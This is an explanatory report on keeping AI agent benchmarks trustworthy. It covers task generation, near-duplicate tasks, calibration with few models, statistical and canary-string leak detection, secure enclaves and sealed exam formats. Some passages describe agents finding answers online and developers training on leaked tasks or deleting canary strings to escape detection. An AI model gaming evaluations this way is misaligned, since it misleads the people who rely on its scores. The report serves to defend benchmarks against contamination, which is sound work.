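In Lu and colleagues' system, checks and the revisions they triggered used 69% of the recorded tokens. The system runs each task's tests on deliberately broken solutions and has another agent attempt the task without seeing the answer. Among 30 tasks whose tests it later revised, only 10 had first-draft tests that caught every broken solution.

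Simple questions take even less work to produce. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) reports generating sets of 10,000 questions for robots, vehicles and drones in 38 to 160 minutes each. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had software build 16 benchmarks of 200 questions from existing datasets, and human reviewers working with an AI model judged 98.2% of the questions correct. But a question about a picture or a recording needs no working environment and no record of an agent's actions, so these figures are little help in estimating the work needed to build an agent task.

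#### Near-copies

Generating tasks in bulk can fill a pool with near-copies, and Claw-Eval-Live's six or seven candidates per seed may be an example. Suppose a pool of 420 tasks has 70 basic problems in six versions each. After one run of 105 tasks, a developer has seen 25% of the tasks but at least one version of about 82% of the problems. If the developer's agent can solve the other versions from memory, as the models in LeakScale partly could when names were changed, the pool's effective size is closer to 70 than to 420.

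Work sessions provide more variety than seeds, but less than their number suggests. Two code projects supplied 77 of Lu and colleagues' 242 tasks, while 24 projects supplied one each. Tasks from the same project differ, but an agent trained on one has already seen much of the code for the next.

An operator can limit this by capping the number of tasks per project or seed and keeping all versions of a problem in the same block, so that a developer gets them together or not at all. It can also train a small model on half of the versions and test it on the other half. If the model does much better on that second half than on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty, the versions are too alike. Automatic generation can therefore probably make up the shortfall in the number of tasks at m = 13, but no published figures show that it can supply 5,460 distinct agent tasks every quarter.

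### What a dozen models reveal about one task

Adaptive selection also needs trial runs, but their cost isn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues estimate that a full run of Claw-Eval-Live cost between $0.56 and $31.61 in model fees. All 13 runs cost about $77 in total, or 73 cents per task for the 13 runs combined.

Exposure limits make tasks hard to calibrate because too few different models attempt each one. According to *S2A3*, exam operators traditionally need hundreds of responses to calibrate an item. An agent task that the operator retires after 13 showings will never have that many. Running the same model many times measures that model better, but it doesn't show how the task separates strong models from weak ones.

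Duolingo avoids separate trials by putting new items straight into the live test. Its program predicts an item's properties from features such as how common a word is. It gives the item less influence on scores while the prediction is uncertain, and it updates the prediction with every answer. Items that poorly distinguish stronger test takers from weaker ones gradually come up less often, so nobody has to decide when to retire them. This works because many thousands of people take the test. If a dozen models took a benchmark, the prediction for a new task would hardly change before the task was used up.

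If six of 12 models pass a task, the 95% interval for its pass rate among similar models runs from about 21% to 79%. In Claw-Eval-Live, all 13 models failed 27 of the tasks, but even a task with that result could have a true pass rate of up to about 20%. Results can also change from run to run. Lu and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and agent program three times on each task, and the result differed among the three runs in 22.8% of cases.

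### Finding tasks that have leaked

Exam operators look for leaked questions by comparing success with expectation. For each recent candidate, the program estimates ability from the other questions and calculates the chance P of a right answer to this one. With u = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it computes

z = Σ(u − P) / √ΣP(1 − P).

Suppose 200 candidates each had a 50% chance of answering correctly, and 125 did. The expected number is 100 with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 3.5, which is hard to explain by luck. In sequential monitoring, the program repeats this test on the latest group of candidates as answers come in. It needs a strict threshold because frequent checks make false alarms more likely.

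With 12 models, the same method is almost useless. If each model has a 50% chance of passing a clean task, the operator must flag a task only after at least ten models pass it to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. A leak that raised every model's chance to 70% would produce ten or more passes only about 25% of the time. In a pool of 420 tasks with 20 leaked ones, the operator would flag about five leaked tasks and eight clean ones. If the leak reached only one developer, whose models made up two of the 12, the operator would have less than a 6% chance of flagging a leaked task, even if both models always passed it.

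A second clue that a person has seen a question before is an unusually fast correct answer, such as one given in ten seconds when most similar questions take them a minute. For agents, the number of steps is a better measure than time, which depends partly on how busy the servers are. An unusually short run is still weak evidence, since a good agent may simply be efficient.

Transcripts are far more informative than times or pass counts. If an agent uses a hidden requirement that it never looked up and couldn't have inferred, one run can be enough to retire the task. Transcripts also show when an agent found the answer online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

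#### Seen and unseen groups

A third approach to human cheating models prior knowledge directly by estimating a candidate's ability twice, once from questions presumed secure and once from questions that may have leaked. A candidate who does much better on the second group probably knew some of those questions in advance.

An operator that keeps a record for each developer can run a cleaner version of this test. It randomly splits the tasks into two groups, sends a developer only one group, and tests the developer's next model on both. Because the split is random, a consistent difference in scores between the groups points to exposure rather than a difference in difficulty.

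With 105 tasks per group, the difference between scores on seen and unseen tasks has a standard error of 6.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the operator needs about 380 tasks per group. Combining results across developers helps more. If 12 developers each have a model tested on 105 seen and 105 unseen tasks, and the results are independent, the average gap has a standard error of about two points. The operator could then tell that exposure was raising scores in general, but not which developer or task was responsible.

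#### Marker strings

An operator can also put a different random canary string into each developer's copy of the tasks. If a later model can complete the string, its developer must have trained on that copy or obtained a model's output that contained it. If the developer reveals the model's probabilities, the operator can compare the probability of the real string with those of 999 unused ones. A model that wasn't exposed to the real string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first.

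Marker strings rarely give false alarms, but a developer can easily delete the string and train on the rest of the task, so not finding the marker doesn't show that the task was kept out of training. An invented detail that the task needs, such as an unusual invoice number, is harder to remove.

None of these methods can show from a dozen pass-or-fail results that an individual task hasn't been exposed. An operator should therefore retire tasks on a schedule and use transcripts and markers to retire some early. It also makes sense to retire tasks that every current model passes, like the 19 such tasks in Claw-Eval-Live, because later models will probably pass them too. A task that every model fails may still be useful, once someone has checked that it can be solved.

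### Private reserves and sealed hardware

An operator can hold some tasks in reserve and run them on a developer's servers only when it needs a trustworthy score. The reserve lasts longer if the operator uses it rarely, for instance only for models that claim first place. But the first run on a hosted model exposes the tasks to its developer, so the operator can't rely on them again for that developer's models.

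Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a way around this. They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company that owns it can't read the contents. Many of the researchers work for Google, which supplied the model. The procedure works as follows:

1. One side rents the hardware and starts the enclave.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it is the software they agreed on.
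3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that will handle its material.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a safety benchmark's reserve prompts, which no model had processed before. If the same approach worked perfectly for agents, a run would no longer count as an exposure. The operator could give the same 105 tasks to every developer repeatedly, and would need new ones mainly to keep up with demand.

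That is not yet practical. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, and they relied on Google's own services to verify the chip's signature. The test used a small model on a single graphics chip, while the strongest models need many. An agent benchmark would also have to fit its containers and simulated services into the enclave. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing cost.

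### Sealed exams with rolling renewal

Other proposals assume that developers will see the tasks and are designed to make this harmless. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a prototype platform. Contributors write private tests with programs to score the answers, and publish a fingerprint of each test so that they can't change it later. The platform runs each test once on every registered model. At least three reviewers rate each test, and its weight in the scores depends 70% on their ratings and 30% on the contributor's reputation. New tests replace old ones, which the platform then publishes with all the answers.

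Developers have to register, provide access to their models and accept that they can't repeat a test. Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose for misconduct. Reviewers see small random portions of live tests in a form that is hard to copy.

The prototype tests new models as soon as they arrive. Wohnig and colleagues admit that a new model may have trained on tests that its developer's earlier models took. The new model's score becomes fair only once all the tests that predate its arrival have been retired. The rule of one attempt per model therefore has the same weakness as an exposure cap that counts runs.

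Their stricter option avoids this. Developers register for a fixed date, every model takes the same secret tests at once, and the platform never uses those tests again. Logs don't matter because all the models are finished before any developer sees a task. The exposure rate is 1, as on a paper exam, but each task is new to everyone.

This also changes the replacement rate, because each sitting uses n new tasks however many developers take part and however many models they enter. One sitting a quarter needs 105 new tasks instead of 420, while four a quarter need 420 but avoid the early leaks in the table above. Sittings can also be short. Li and colleagues' 13 runs took between 79 minutes and about four hours each, which leaves little time to train on the tasks. However, developers have to wait for the next date, and the operator has to link scores between sittings without reusing any tasks.

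*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a similar event and adds rules against tuning. Developers commit to a fixed version of each model before the event, and the organisers run every entry with the same program. People who write tasks can't enter models in the same round unless strict barriers separate the two roles. If the organisers find a fault in a grader, they announce it, fix it and rerun every entry. After the event, they publish the tasks and the scoring code. The organisers still have to trust developers not to change hosted models during the event.

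Cruz and Aji would also keep the task types secret and publish only the rules, such as the answer format and the time and tool limits. This makes it harder to practise for the event, but a benchmark based on public demand can't keep its task types fully secret.
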